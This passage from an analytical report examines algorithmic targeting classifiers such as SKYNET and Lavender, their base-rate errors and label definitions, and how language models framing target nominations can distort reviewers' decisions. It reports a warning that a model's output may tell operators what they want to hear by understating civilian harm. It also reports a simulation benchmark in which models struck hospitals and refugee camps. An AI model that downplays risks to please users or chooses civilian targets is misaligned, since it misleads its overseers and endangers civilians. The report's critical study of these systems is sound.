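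More than a quarter of the names are wrong, although the system clears 99 per cent of the people who aren't militants. This is because the base rate, the proportion of militants in the population, is low. There are about 32 other people for every militant, so wrongly listing even 1 per cent of them adds many names. If only 5,000 of the million were militants, the same system would list 4,500 of them along with 9,950 other people, and its precision would be 31 per cent.

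Now suppose that the checkers use a broader definition, "affiliate", and that half of the 9,700 people listed in error fit it. The checkers will mark 31,850 names as correct and report a precision of 87 per cent. The list is unchanged, so a force that attacked everyone on it would kill the same people.

The broader definition also makes the list look less complete. If 100,000 people in the population are affiliates under that definition, the list contains only 32 per cent of them. An official who reports only the precision leaves this out, and can improve the reported figure just by broadening the definition.

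The threshold has an even larger effect. The figures below are invented, and the middle row is the list of 36,700.

| Threshold | Militants listed | Others listed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 18,000 (60%) | 970 (0.1%) | 95% |
| Middle | 27,000 (90%) | 9,700 (1%) | 74% |
| Low | 29,100 (97%) | 48,500 (5%) | 38% |

Lowering the threshold from the middle to the low setting adds 40,900 people, of whom 2,100, or about 5 per cent, are militants. A lower threshold adds people with weaker evidence against them than those already listed, so a check at one threshold gives little information about names added later at another. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* warns that a low threshold could produce an effectively indiscriminate campaign, and argues that human involvement probably matters most in setting the threshold.

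### SKYNET

The base-rate problem was much more severe in a classifier that the US National Security Agency (NSA) tested in Pakistan. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces the agency's slides, dated June 2012. NSA analysts wanted to find couriers working for al-Qaeda's senior leaders by examining the calling and travel patterns of about 55 million phones. They had seven known courier phones to learn from.

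The analysts withheld one courier phone at a time, trained the classifier on the rest, and tested whether it could pick out the withheld phone from among 100,000 phones chosen at random. They assumed none of the random phones belonged to a target. The best early version found half the couriers while wrongly flagging 0.18 per cent of the random phones. Adding more training examples cut that rate to 0.008 per cent.

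Even the lower rate means about 4,400 false alarms among 55 million phones. If Pakistan had 200 courier phones, the classifier would have produced a list of 4,500 phones that included 100 of them, a precision of about 2 per cent. The estimates are also fragile because they rest on small counts. Half of seven couriers is three or four phones, and 0.008 per cent of 100,000 is eight.

To get the extra examples, the analysts searched one office's intelligence reports for the word "courier" and kept the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. This is a very loose proxy label, because a report might mention a number that belonged to a courier, a courier's brother, or someone investigators had cleared. Selecting numbers for their travel also gave the classifier more examples of whatever movements the analysts already considered suspicious.

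Among phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmed Zaidan. The slides list him as an al-Qaeda member and as an employee of the news network Al Jazeera. A reporter who covers armed groups may travel and make calls much as a courier does. The classifier could detect that resemblance, but it could not distinguish carrying messages for al-Qaeda from interviewing its leaders.

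The analysts were encouraged that 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already under surveillance, when a random 500 would have included fewer than one. This overlap is evidence that the ranking was better than chance, but it measures agreement with the agency's earlier suspicions and doesn't explain the other 479 phones.

Benton Institute's *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* summarises a critique that links the programme to drone strikes. It quotes Michael Hayden, the former CIA and NSA director, saying in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". But the slides describe a search for phones to monitor and don't mention strikes, so they can't support an estimate of how many people died because of this classifier.

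### Lavender

Much more is publicly known about how officers used Lavender than about how it works. Six Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that it rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

About two weeks into the war, according to these officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred Lavender selections by hand. They judged 90 per cent to be affiliated with Hamas, and the army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying evidence.

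The main weakness is the word "affiliated", because Hamas ran Gaza's government, with its police and ministries, as well as a military wing. +972 Magazine treats the remaining 10 per cent as people outside the military wing, but a check for affiliation doesn't show that the other 90 per cent were inside it. If one in five of the confirmed affiliates was a civilian employee, only 72 per cent of the list would belong to the military wing, and a list of 37,000 would contain about 10,400 wrong names instead of 3,700. The sample size is a smaller problem, since with 300 people chance alone would move the result by only about three percentage points either way.

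A person who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the team used "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers among the examples. Data on employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry also went into the system. Some of those employees may also have fought, so their status as lawful targets is open to dispute. But the same person said that training on their communications would make the software more likely to select other civilians whose phone use looked similar.

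B. said that the number of marked people depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". The "bar" could mean the score threshold or the definition of an operative, and B. described changes to both. On days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower scores. At other times, they defined an operative more broadly, and the software began to mark police officers and civil defence staff. Either change could make the 90 per cent figure out of date.

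Lavender also made errors unrelated to the definition. It sometimes flagged people who shared a name and nickname with an operative, or who used a phone that an operative had once owned. The officers said their only check on junior targets was to confirm that the person was male. That check would catch the error if an operative's wife was using his phone, but not if his brother or son was.

Some of the officers defended the system. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and another officer argued that in war there is no time to build a full case against every junior militant. The comparison with grieving soldiers deserves serious consideration, because human judgment also has an error rate and nobody has published it. But it supports using the software only if the software made fewer errors than soldiers would have, and a check of "affiliation"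 can't establish whether it did so in identifying fighters.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. In a reply to the Guardian, it denied using AI to pick out terrorists or to predict who might be one. In a longer statement, the IDF (2024, last updated October 2026) describes Lavender as a database that cross-references intelligence that analysts have already gathered, assessed and categorised. The IDF says its procedures require an analyst to identify each target and an authorised officer to approve it, and that inclusion in the database can't be the only basis for targeting someone. The Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan likewise call such tools "a very preliminary" part of the targeting process, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024).

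The denial of prediction is hard to reconcile with Unit 8200's presentation, in which the speaker described ranking people and choosing a threshold. It could still be accurate if "Lavender" is the name of the database and a different program computes the scores. Even then, the question about labels remains, because the quality of a database of people whom analysts have "categorised" depends on the quality of their categories.

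Later reporting supports parts of both accounts. The New York Times investigation *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) reports that 16 soldiers and officials described databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, one of them called Lavender. This is closer to the IDF's description, although six officers said that some of the data was out of date. Some officers confirmed a man as a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing, but three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The IDF replied that this was never policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

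The Washington Post's sources did describe a percentage score. They said vetting a recommendation from Lavender or its sister system for buildings, the Gospel, took from three minutes to five hours. At the start of the war, the military reduced the human intelligence required to support a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one, and some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without any corroboration.

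These accounts make it quite likely that some targets received only a 20-second check, but unlikely that all did. Kahn and colleagues, who doubt the early reports, attribute Lavender's use to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders accepted. If they are right, the commanders who set that level are responsible for its effects, but the level would still have meant little without a clear definition of what the commanders were confident about.

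Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, notes that nobody outside the military knows exactly what data Lavender uses and that the reports are difficult to verify. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI gave mass bombardment the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions. That description fits where officers treated a listing as sufficient grounds for a strike. Most of the names on a list of 37,000 could have come from a single decision about where to set the threshold, even though the list looks like 37,000 findings about individuals.

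### When strikes supply the next examples

A classifier can also learn from its own errors as if they were correct. Suppose the 1,000 "militants" in a training set include 900 real ones. A force then kills 1,000 people from the classifier's list, which has a precision of 74 per cent, and records all of them as militants. If the developers add the dead to the training set, it will have 2,000 positive examples, of whom 1,640 are real militants. The share of positive examples that are correct will have fallen from 90 to 82 per cent.

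The 260 new errors are worse than random errors because they are the civilians whom the first version of the classifier rated most similar to militants. Training on them reinforces the patterns that produced the errors. If the developers also use the strike records to test the new version, it will be scored as correct each time it labels one of those civilians a militant.

When a force records a dead man as a militant, other people's scores can rise even if nobody retrains the software, because everyone who shared a chat group with him now has a tie to a known militant. In the formula above, one such group adds 2 to z, which is enough to raise a cousin's score from 0.27 to 0.73 and put him on the list.

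There is no public evidence that Israel or the United States has trained a targeting classifier on strike records in this way, but some of the conditions for it have existed. US officials reportedly counted unidentified men killed in strikes as combatants, and 11 Israeli officers told Kingsley and his colleagues that the military rarely tried to count dead civilians in its reviews. The IDF says it regularly updates Lavender and verifies the data, but it hasn't described how it records people it has killed.

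Developers can break the loop by leaving a dead person out of the positive class until evidence from outside the original nomination confirms the label. They also need to investigate a random sample of people whom the software did not flag. Otherwise they will learn only about the kinds of people it already flags.

### What a reviewer would need to know

To interpret "operative" on a nomination, a reviewer needs to know how the developers defined the word, where they found their examples, and how often the classifier is wrong about different kinds of people. All of this could fit on one page, as in the example below, which uses invented entries.

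| Item | Entry for "operative" |
|---|---|
| Definition | Member of a rocket or infantry unit; excludes police, civil defence and office staff |
| Source of examples | 2,400 people named in captured unit rosters, 2019–2023; 300 added on an analyst's suspicion alone |
| Use of strike records | Only where later, independent evidence confirmed membership |
| Evidence used for the score | Call records, travel and shared chat groups |
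| Threshold | 0.85, unchanged since the last check |
| Precision | 74% of 400 randomly chosen names above the threshold, judged by analysts who couldn't see the scores |
| People wrongly flagged | 7% of police, civil defence and office staff; 0.5% of other civilians |

The last row uses the error rates from the list of 36,700. Half of the 9,700 errors came from the 70,000 people who fitted only the broader definition, and the other half from the remaining 900,000. The overall error rate of 1 per cent therefore averages a rate of about 7 per cent in the first group and about 0.5 per cent in the second. A reviewer who learns that the man on the screen works for the civil defence service would have good reason to trust the label less.

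From the row on evidence, a reviewer can see whether the label adds anything to the phone calls already in the file.

Armed forces could object that a document like this would teach the enemy how to avoid detection. That is a good reason to classify it, but not to withhold it from reviewers. The workload is a weaker objection, because the developers would write one page for each version of the classifier rather than for each target. It would be harder to find people who can check the labels with better evidence than the software had. For some groups nobody will have that evidence, and the document should list their error rate as "unknown".

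Whoever makes the decision also has to see the page. The Washington Post reports that an Israeli analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but that the intelligence reports for senior commanders didn't show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. One former senior official doubted that even the reports' writers knew.

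## What happens when a language model writes the nomination?

A language model can write the description that a reviewer reads about a man whom a classifier has put on a list. The model selects which facts to include and how to describe them, so it can add a frame that neither the sensor data nor the analyst supplied. In civilian tests, models often changed the tone of the text they summarised, and many gave different advice when researchers reworded the same odds.

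### What is known about military use

US forces have language models on classified networks and have bought them partly for intelligence and planning work. There is no public proof that a model has written a target nomination.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists the main contracts. Since November 2024, Anthropic's Claude has run on a classified cloud service, where its uses include summarising intelligence. Thunderforge, a project that began in March 2025 with Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft, is meant to draft operations plans and orders. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google and xAI for systems to help with planning and targeting. These contracts are good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but not of what any model has produced.

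Accounts of the Iran war are more specific but differ. Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments and "target identification", among other tasks. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes a smaller role, in which Claude helps operators work with Maven's other modules but doesn't directly recommend targets. Both accounts could be true, since Claude could tell an analyst that a building is a "militant safehouse" without recommending it as a target. In March, the Pentagon had not clarified how it was using the model, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026).

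Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon had begun to deploy frontier models tuned for military use, which none of the experiments described below tested. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons does not cover decision-support software, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out, so it sets no rules for how a model describes a target.

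### One note, three changes

Suppose an analyst writes this invented note:

> An adult male, possibly armed, leaves a house and walks to a parked van. The long object he carries could be a rifle or a tool. An untested source links the van's owner to a rocket unit. There is a 60 per cent chance that the man belongs to the unit. A family lives in the house, and there is a 30 per cent chance that a strike on the van injures one of them.

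A model condenses it to two lines:

> Armed operative, likely from a rocket unit, approaching a vehicle. Civilian harm unlikely.

The model has left out the tool, the untested source and the family, and most of the facts it kept favour a strike. This selection of facts is emphasis framing, which could also weaken the case for a strike if a model kept the family and dropped the rocket unit.

The model has also replaced a hedged description, "adult male, possibly armed", with a category, "armed operative". The description covered what the camera showed and marked the weapon as uncertain. The category drops that uncertainty and adds a claim about the man's role. The analyst gave that role a 60 per cent chance. The label therefore presents the role as fact, although the next word, "likely", marks it as uncertain.

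Finally, the model has turned numbers into words. Both words are correct on the US intelligence scale, but people typically take them to mean about 69 and 16 per cent. A typical reader would therefore think the man more likely to be a member than the analyst did, and the family only about half as likely to be hurt. A commander who strikes only when the chance of membership is above 67 per cent would wait after reading "60 per cent" but might strike after reading "likely".

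Human analysts make all of these changes too. In Uruzgan, people turned two "possible children" into one adolescent without software. A fair test of a model would compare its summaries with those of analysts who had the same notes and time. But one risk may be greater with a model. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that its output may match what operators want to hear, for example by understating civilian harm when an accurate estimate would complicate the mission.

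### How often do summaries change the framing?

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four small or older models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. Another model classified each text and its summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's classification differed from the original's in 21.86 per cent of cases on average. For news, the rate ranged from 21.9 per cent for Llama 3 8B to 26.2 per cent for Phi-3-mini, with GPT-3.5-turbo at 24.8 per cent.

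Most changes in the news summaries were between negative and neutral, and every model turned negative texts neutral more often than the reverse. Complete reversals, from positive to negative or vice versa, occurred in less than 1 per cent of the summaries. Even without a reversal, a model could do harm in a nomination if it toned down an analyst's concern about a family.

The 21.86 per cent figure probably slightly overstates real changes, because the classifying model makes mistakes, and a mistake about either text can look like a change. Sentiment is also a crude substitute for what matters in targeting, because "armed operative" and "adult male, possibly armed" might both count as neutral.

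Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, measured something closer to emphasis framing. They compared news summaries by 27 models with human summaries, using 320 expert-labelled examples to calibrate automated judgments. The models' summaries often contained more framing than the human ones, but the rate varied considerably with the topic and the model's training.

Order had a smaller effect. Alessa and colleagues found that about 6 per cent of summaries were clearly more similar to the opening of the source than to its middle. If an analyst puts the weapon first and the family last, some summaries might therefore leave out the family, though the experiment did not track individual facts.

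### Are models themselves swayed by gains and losses?

If a commander asks a model to recommend an option, the wording of the note could influence the model before the commander reads anything. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested this with four problems similar to the 600-lives problem. Before choosing, the models could read up to four cards with further details, such as costs and side effects. The table shows how much loss wording reduced the share of safe choices, in percentage points.

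| Model | No cards | Up to two cards | Up to four cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |

Without cards, every model showed a framing effect at least as large as the roughly 25-point gap typical of people. More information usually reduced the effect, but most cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble, so they could have reduced it by making the safe option more attractive under either wording, without making the models less sensitive to wording.

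Loss aversion is unlikely to explain these effects. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), models' choices implied that a loss counted 0.88 to 1.59 times as much as an equal gain, compared with about 2.25 times for people.

Whether a model reasons before answering may matter more. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people choices between gambles. Models trained for mathematical reasoning, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were insensitive to whether the choices were worded as gains or losses, while conversational models were highly sensitive. Chandramouli and Gernand had asked all six of their models to answer directly.

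But reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem when there is nothing to calculate. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for advice on 240 medical, financial, legal and career decisions. One version of a question might give an 80 per cent chance of success, and the other a 20 per cent chance of not succeeding. The models could answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and their answers differed between the two versions in 32.4 per cent of cases. The rate was 33.4 per cent for GPT-5, 22.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 23.4 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and 63.3 per cent for GPT-4o-mini.

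Across the two experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro was insensitive to wording in the gambles but changed its advice with the wording in 32.6 per cent of Zhang's cases. In a smaller test with more conversational questions, the rate was 14.1 per cent. Wording probably mattered more for the advice questions because they did not state how much each outcome was worth, while the gambles had a best answer in expected money. A decision about a strike is like the advice questions in this respect, since no formula in the file gives the value of a civilian's life relative to a soldier's.

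Only 0.63 per cent of Zhang's cases changed directly between "yes" and "no". Most often, the model gave an uncertain answer after the gain wording and advised against the action after the loss wording. If this carried over to targeting, a model would advise against the strike more often when given "30 per cent chance of injuring a family member" than when given "70 per cent chance of injuring nobody".

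Zhang and colleagues also tried two remedies on three of the models. Telling the models to look past the wording reduced changes in advice from 34.2 to 22.8 per cent. Stating both probabilities reduced changes to 6.7 per cent, about the same as when a model received an identical question twice. Both remedies made the advice more consistent, but that doesn't show the advice was good.

None of the models in these experiments was among the strongest available by the end of 2026. The results show that the problem is common in models of that generation, but they can't be used as error rates for current ones.

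### What does a model mean by "likely"?

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared the percentages that 19 models assigned to 11 words for likelihood with averages from earlier research on people. The models ranked the words in the same order as people did, but generally gave higher numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", at about 51 per cent for models and 37 per cent for people. A model that reads "possibly armed" may therefore treat the chance that the person is armed as about even when the analyst meant a lower probability.

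Because models attach a higher probability to "unlikely" than people do, a person who reads "civilian harm unlikely" in a model's nomination would tend to infer a lower risk than the model's estimate.

Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked separately what number that word stood for. The second number differed from the first by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, 12.8 for GPT-4o-mini and 27.7 for Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 8B would have done better by answering "50" every time. Even a small error can matter near a threshold. If a 60 per cent chance is read back as 68, it passes the commander's threshold of 67.

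A model that can define "likely" sensibly may still use it badly. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared the words GPT-4o attached to its quiz answers with whether those answers were correct. On a set of science questions, the probability that best fitted its use of "very likely" was 0.355, while people understand the phrase as about 0.853. The fitted values are statistical estimates, not simple success rates, and the value for plain "likely" was zero, which suggests that some of them are unreliable. They also concern only one older model and one quiz.

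### Models in a simulated war

Drinkall's benchmark of October 2025 tested which targets models choose. In each simulation, one model ran six fictional countries that fought an air war over 14 turns. On each turn, a country could take up to three actions from a menu of 30, which included strikes on five military, five civilian and five dual-use targets (such as power stations and ports). Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, which newer ones have since replaced.

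| Model | Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | Average number of such strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 |
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 |

The six countries could take up to 252 actions in a simulation, so even Llama 3.1 used only a small fraction of them on civilian targets. But those targets included a hospital and a refugee camp, both labeled as such on the menu. Expected civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from about 17 in the early turns to 28 in the late ones.

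Drinkall varied the wording only by setting the scenario in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, and the region made no significant difference to the number of civilian strikes. The labels on the targets stayed the same, so the benchmark measures whether models will attack places already described as civilian. At Minab, the database described a school as a military facility. To test that kind of error, a researcher would have to present the same building once as a school and once as a military facility.

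Drinkall acknowledges that a menu with so many strike options may have encouraged aggression, and the study had no human comparison group. The models were also playing governments at war, which is a different task from summarising an analyst's note.

### Could a model improve the wording?

A model could also correct the frames that people introduce. It can apply one vocabulary to every file, which human analysts have rarely managed. When Petridis and colleagues repeatedly gave GPT-5.4 the same number, it chose the same word almost every time, whereas Sherman Kent's colleagues disagreed widely about the meaning of a phrase they had all approved. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes how developers can also train a model to choose words according to what readers understand by them.

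A model could also check labels. Given the invented note and its summary, it could flag that nothing in the note establishes "operative" and that the summary omits "possibly". It could then restore the mention of the family. In Minab, a model with web access could have compared the entry for a Guard facility with the school's online presence and flagged the conflict. That would have helped only if someone had set it to look for civilian uses and a planner had acted on the warning.

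Models don't necessarily state the sources and assumptions behind their advice unless asked. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, Nias, Aryal and colleagues had people rate 240 model outputs, including advice on whether to engage an enemy ship. The raters generally found the advice plausible and easy to act on, but gave it an average of only 2.43 out of 5 for making its sources and assumptions clear. The raters often disagreed, so the exact scores mean little.

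Consistency can also spread errors. A model that always turns "adult male, possibly armed" into "armed operative" would repeat the error in thousands of nominations, whereas an analyst who uses "operative" carelessly affects only their own files. Reviewers would not discover the model's error by comparing those nominations, because they would all use the same wording.

No published experiment has tested either effect with military reviewers. The 2026 studies of Israeli personnel and West Point cadets did not compare software's descriptions of a target with people's. A direct test would give reviewers summaries of the same intelligence written by a model, by an analyst, and by an analyst whose draft a model had checked. It would then compare their decisions with those of reviewers who had read the original notes.

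## Can a display present a target without tilting the decision?

No display can be neutral, because its designers have to choose what comes first and what to leave out. But a display can remove some known distortions and make weak evidence easier to recognise. Most trials of these remedies have involved doctors, students or members of the public, and some remedies that sounded sensible have done badly.

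### Both halves of the number

Dual presentation means giving the reviewer the positive and negative forms of a fact together, as in "three of the ten will die and seven will survive". Because the numbers add up to ten, "three" can't mean "at least three".

In DeKay's experiment on risky choices, complete descriptions reduced the gap between gain and loss wording from 24 points to about 10. A display probably needs to show the gain and loss wordings side by side, because Mayiwar's participants answered both versions one after the other and still took more risks when the options described losses.

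Dual presentation adds just a few words per line, but it corrects only equivalence framing. A nomination could state how many people next door would die and how many would survive, yet still describe the danger of waiting and omit the danger of killing the wrong man.

### Counts instead of percentages

Natural frequencies present probabilities as counts. In the earlier example of 1,000 men with similar calls, 160 of the 240 men labelled "operative" belonged to the rocket unit. In percentages, 20 per cent of the men are members, and the software labels 80 per cent of the members and 10 per cent of the others. Many people who read only these percentages would put the chance that a labelled man is a member at about 80 per cent, when it is 67. The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found in 1995 that students solved problems like this far more often when given counts, though they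 still got about half wrong.

The main difficulty is estimating how many of the 1,000 men are members. A count can make a guess look exact as easily as a percentage can.

### Descriptions instead of instructions

A display can also describe what the software found and leave the conclusion to the reviewer. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested a version of this with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each participant read summaries of eight calls to an imaginary crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. They were told to call the police if they thought he might turn violent and to send medical help otherwise. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and religion.

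Some participants decided alone, while others received advice from a language model. In some groups, the researchers had biased the model to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice was either an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a description ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence").

The table gives odds ratios. A figure above 1 means participants were more likely to call the police for these men than for white men, or for men whose religion the summary didn't mention.

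| Participants and men in crisis | No advice | Biased instruction | Biased description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, African-American men | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians, Muslim men | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts, African-American men | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts, Muslim men | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the biased instructions produced statistically significant disparities. The benefit of descriptions is clearer for religion than for race. Judging by the published margins of error, the difference for race among clinicians (1.54 versus 1.12) could easily be chance, while the difference for religion (1.49 versus 0.79) probably isn't.

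Descriptive flags seem to have helped by making all advice less influential. An instruction from the biased model to call the police nearly tripled the odds that a clinician would do so, while a flag from the same model had no measurable effect. But non-experts also largely ignored flags from the unbiased model. Clinicians followed those flags somewhat, but less than they followed instructions. The trial measured bias rather than accuracy, so it doesn't show which format led to better decisions.

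A more recent trial measured the quality of decisions and found an advantage for direct advice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 US critical care physicians six difficult cases, all but one with advice from software. A panel of five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose an optimal one 56.3 per cent of the time, compared with 47.9 per cent for those who saw several options to consider and 42.9 per cent for those who saw options to avoid. Without advice, physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1 per cent of the time, which did not differ significantly from the rate in any of the three groups.

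The recommendations were poor. Physicians who always followed them would have made optimal choices only 31.8 per cent of the time. The physicians in the study did better than that because they often adjusted a bad recommendation to a similar but better treatment. Some reported that a recommendation they disagreed with made them re-examine the patient. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) also found that recommendations helped in medical emergencies. Software that only summarised information did no better than no software, while information combined with recommendations improved decisions.

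These results are compatible if an instruction has more influence than a description. An instruction would then do more harm when the advice is biased and readers can't correct it, and more good when the advice is sound or gives an expert something to improve. Target reviewers have less room to adjust than the physicians did. A commander can choose a smaller weapon or a different hour, but neither helps if the man isn't a member of the armed group.

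None of the three trials tested replacing "operative" with "adult male". Adam's flag was a conclusion about risk, much like a category label. The trials therefore bear more directly on whether software should print "strike recommended" than on whether it should print "operative".

### Warnings and objections

Warning reviewers about bias is easy, but there is little evidence that it works. Charles Lord and colleagues reported in 1984 that telling students to be objective did little to stop them favouring studies that agreed with their views on the death penalty. It was more effective to ask them whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had been the opposite.

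Dobos and colleagues warned all their Australian trainees that labels could be wrong, so their experiment can't show whether the warning made a difference. A general warning on every nomination also gives a reviewer no reason to doubt one nomination more than another.

Asking for the case against a strike gives the reviewer a specific task. For the invented nomination, the reviewer might answer that a night watchman could have the same records. But writing these answers takes time, and a reviewer who has to write hundreds a day may start copying the previous one.

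If software writes the case against a strike, a bad objection could persuade a reviewer to reject a sound nomination. In Sivaraman's trial, unaided physicians chose certain treatments 15.5 per cent of the time, but this fell to 4.1 per cent when the software wrongly advised against those treatments.

Another option is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the label. Every West Point cadet tested by Kahn and colleagues did this, so the experiment can't show whether doing so made them less dependent on the advice.

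### Does more detail improve judgment?

In *Black Box Warfare*, Israeli personnel preferred recommendations from human analysts to those from software until they saw more of the underlying information. According to the abstract, which Schneier reprints, the added detail led to "more thoughtful evaluations". But the gap in approval could have disappeared for other reasons.

Suppose reviewers see 100 sound and 100 unsound nominations from software. Without detail, they approve 60 of the sound ones and 40 of the unsound ones. With detail, they approve 120 in total, as many as they would approve from a human analyst. If those are 80 sound and 40 unsound, the reviewers have become better at telling the two apart. If they are 70 sound and 50 unsound, the reviewers' discrimination is practically unchanged and they have only become more willing to approve. Both results would remove the preference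 for human analysts, but the second would add ten mistaken strikes.

The detail may well have improved judgment, since people can usually decide better with more relevant evidence. Confirming this would require counting correct and incorrect approvals. Shereshevsky, who helped design the experiment, also stresses that it is a single study with clear limitations.

### The nomination, rewritten

The version below applies these remedies to the invented nomination. It keeps the original evidence and the assumption that each of the three links to the rocket unit has an 80 per cent chance of being true.

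| Field | Original entry | Rewritten entry |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Operative | Adult male; no weapon visible; role unknown. Software label: "operative", meaning a member of a fighting unit, based only on the calls and visits below |
| Confidence | Likely | Of 100 men with evidence like this, about 51 would be members of the rocket unit and 49 would not (range: 40 to 65 members) |
| If the force strikes | Ten civilians live in the adjoining building; three of the ten will die | Of ten civilians next door, an estimated three die and seven survive. If the man is not a member, he is a fourth civilian death. Passers-by not counted |
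| If the force waits | If he remains free, the man will help to fire rockets at a friendly base within days | If he is a member, he may help to fire rockets at a friendly base within days. If he is not, waiting spares him and avoids the deaths next door for no loss |
| Evidence | Eleven calls in 30 days to a number attributed to a rocket unit; four night visits to a warehouse; content of calls unknown; no weapon visible | The same, plus who attributed the number to the unit, when, and on what grounds |
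| Case against | None | A night watchman or a fighter's brother could have the same records. Nobody has checked who works at the warehouse |

The category field now separates what the camera shows from what the software inferred. Listing the label's sources prevents a reviewer from counting the same phone calls twice. The description reads "no weapon visible" because camera footage can't prove that a man is unarmed.

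The confidence field replaces "likely" with counts and specifies what they refer to. The range shows that 51 is an estimate, and a reviewer can check the three links in the evidence.

The line on civilian harm now includes the chance that the target is himself a civilian, which the original estimate left out. This adds 0.49 to the three expected civilian deaths, for an average of about 3.5.

The threat statement now uses "may" instead of "will" and makes the threat conditional on his being a member, which corrects the pseudocertainty in the original. The new entry also describes the harm each action could cause or prevent. The evidence field lets a reviewer trace the judgment about the phone number to its source and check whether that judgment is old or rests on a single informant.

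The new version is more than twice as long. If it took one more minute to read, a force attacking 340 targets a day, as the United States did in Iran, would need another five hours and 40 minutes of reviewers' time each day. A large staff could easily absorb that, but the extra minute would be a serious problem for a commander who has two minutes to decide.

### Is the new version neutral?

The display isn't neutral, because the order of its fields alone could favour rejection. A reviewer reads "no weapon visible; role unknown" before reaching the rockets, and the case against the nomination comes last, where it may be easiest to remember. Designers could measure the effect of order by showing different orders to different reviewers and comparing their decisions, but each reviewer would still see the fields in some order and could be swayed by it.

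The rewritten entry also omits the number of soldiers at the base, what earlier rockets did there, and whether the unit could fire without this man. Adding those facts might make the strike look more urgent, while adding the ages of the people next door might do the opposite. A designer has no rule for deciding when the entry is complete.

Designers still have to choose a reference point, by describing soldiers' lives as lost by waiting or saved by striking. They also have to choose which group to count. Suppose 74 of every 100 people on the software's list are members, compared with 51 of every 100 men with this evidence. A display could truthfully print either figure. A commander who strikes only above 67 per cent would strike after reading 74 and wait after reading 51. The figure of 51 is better here because it concerns this man's evidence, but only someone who knew where both figures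 came from could tell.

*Owning Decisions* similarly argues that decision-support software can favour some goals over others even when it only describes a situation. The file shows a man's calls but not his working hours because someone decided to collect calls and nobody collected the hours.

Removing labels to avoid a tilt also removes useful information. In the earlier example, 200 of the 1,000 men are members. A force with enough drones to watch 240 men will watch 160 members if it follows the software's labels, but only about 48 if it hides the labels and chooses at random. Without the labels, the drones would spend far more time following civilians. A true label with a known error rate should therefore usually stay on the display, along with that error rate.

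### What the Pentagon tried

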